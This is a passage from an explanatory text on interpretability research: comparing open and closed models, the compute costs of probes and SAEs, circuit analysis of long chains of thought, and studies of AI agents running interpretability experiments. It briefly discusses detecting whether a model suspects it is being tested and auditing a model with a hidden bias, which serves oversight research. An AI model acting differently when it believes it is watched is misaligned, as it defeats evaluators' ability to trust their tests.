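When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can usually work only with its outputs. This hardly changes the first steps in studying a wrong answer or an outdated fact, because both begin with prompts. It changes the method much more when the question is whether the model suspects it is being tested. A researcher could make the same request in a test-like setting and an ordinary one and compare the answers, but this would reveal a suspicion only if it affected the model's behaviour.

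Studying a similar open model can suggest what to look for in a closed one, but how much carries over is uncertain. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a study of GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, in which only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts across the models. If separately trained copies of one design differ that much, a particular neuron in an open model is a poor guide to a closed one. A prediction about behaviour is more useful because the researcher can test it by prompting the closed model.

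Model size affects some methods more than others. A probe stays small however large the model is, but training an SAE can take more than a day on one processor even for a model with under a billion weights, according to Mueller and colleagues. Barez and colleagues report that training transcoders that span several layers can take thousands of processor-hours for a model with 9 billion weights. These compute demands favour probes, gradient-based screening and already released SAEs for large models. A small model from the same family is convenient for debugging an experiment, but the final test still has to run on the large one.

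Circuit analysis is especially awkward for long reasoning because, as Barez and colleagues note, most discovery methods explain the choice of one token, so a chain of thought with 5,000 tokens could require thousands of separate analyses. It is better to find the decisive sentence first. The researcher can cut the reasoning off at different points, let the model continue 20 times from each, and see where the wrong answer becomes likely. Testing a cut-off after each of 100 sentences takes 2,000 continuations. If the error rate only rises as the reasoning proceeds, a binary search needs about seven cut-off points, or 140 continuations. The researcher can then focus activation patching on the decisive sentence.

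Probes also raise more false alarms on long outputs. If a probe wrongly flags one token in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, it will flag almost 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers. Researchers should therefore set its threshold using complete answers of realistic length.

### AI agents that choose the tools

Barez and colleagues describe how an AI agent might carry out such a procedure by itself. To investigate a model with a hidden gender bias, the agent could train a probe for gender, turn the probe's direction into a steering vector, and test whether the model uses that direction. The agent would also choose the layers and token positions.

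The evidence so far comes from narrower tasks. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of previously studied circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and write its own prompts. Across six tasks it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component.

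Its explanations often matched the published ones, but being free to choose experiments gave it no consistent advantage on these tasks over a much simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in one go. Claude Opus 4.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may design better experiments.

Matching published explanations is also a flawed test. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model had memorised the findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. Sometimes the published explanation was doubtful. Earlier researchers described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a check on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time.

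None of this shows whether an agent can choose well between methods such as a probe, a circuit and a prompt, and related results are not encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite work in which activation oracles gave agents no clear benefit, and agents in AuditBench often used informative tools poorly. An agent can still save time by running a screen and proposing candidates, but it should have to outperform a fixed sequence of experiments.

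Barez and colleagues suggest that people check a random sample of an agent's explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automatic checks have flagged. They also recommend testing agents on mechanisms with known explanations. Given the signs of memorisation, these mechanisms should be newly planted and their explanations unpublished.
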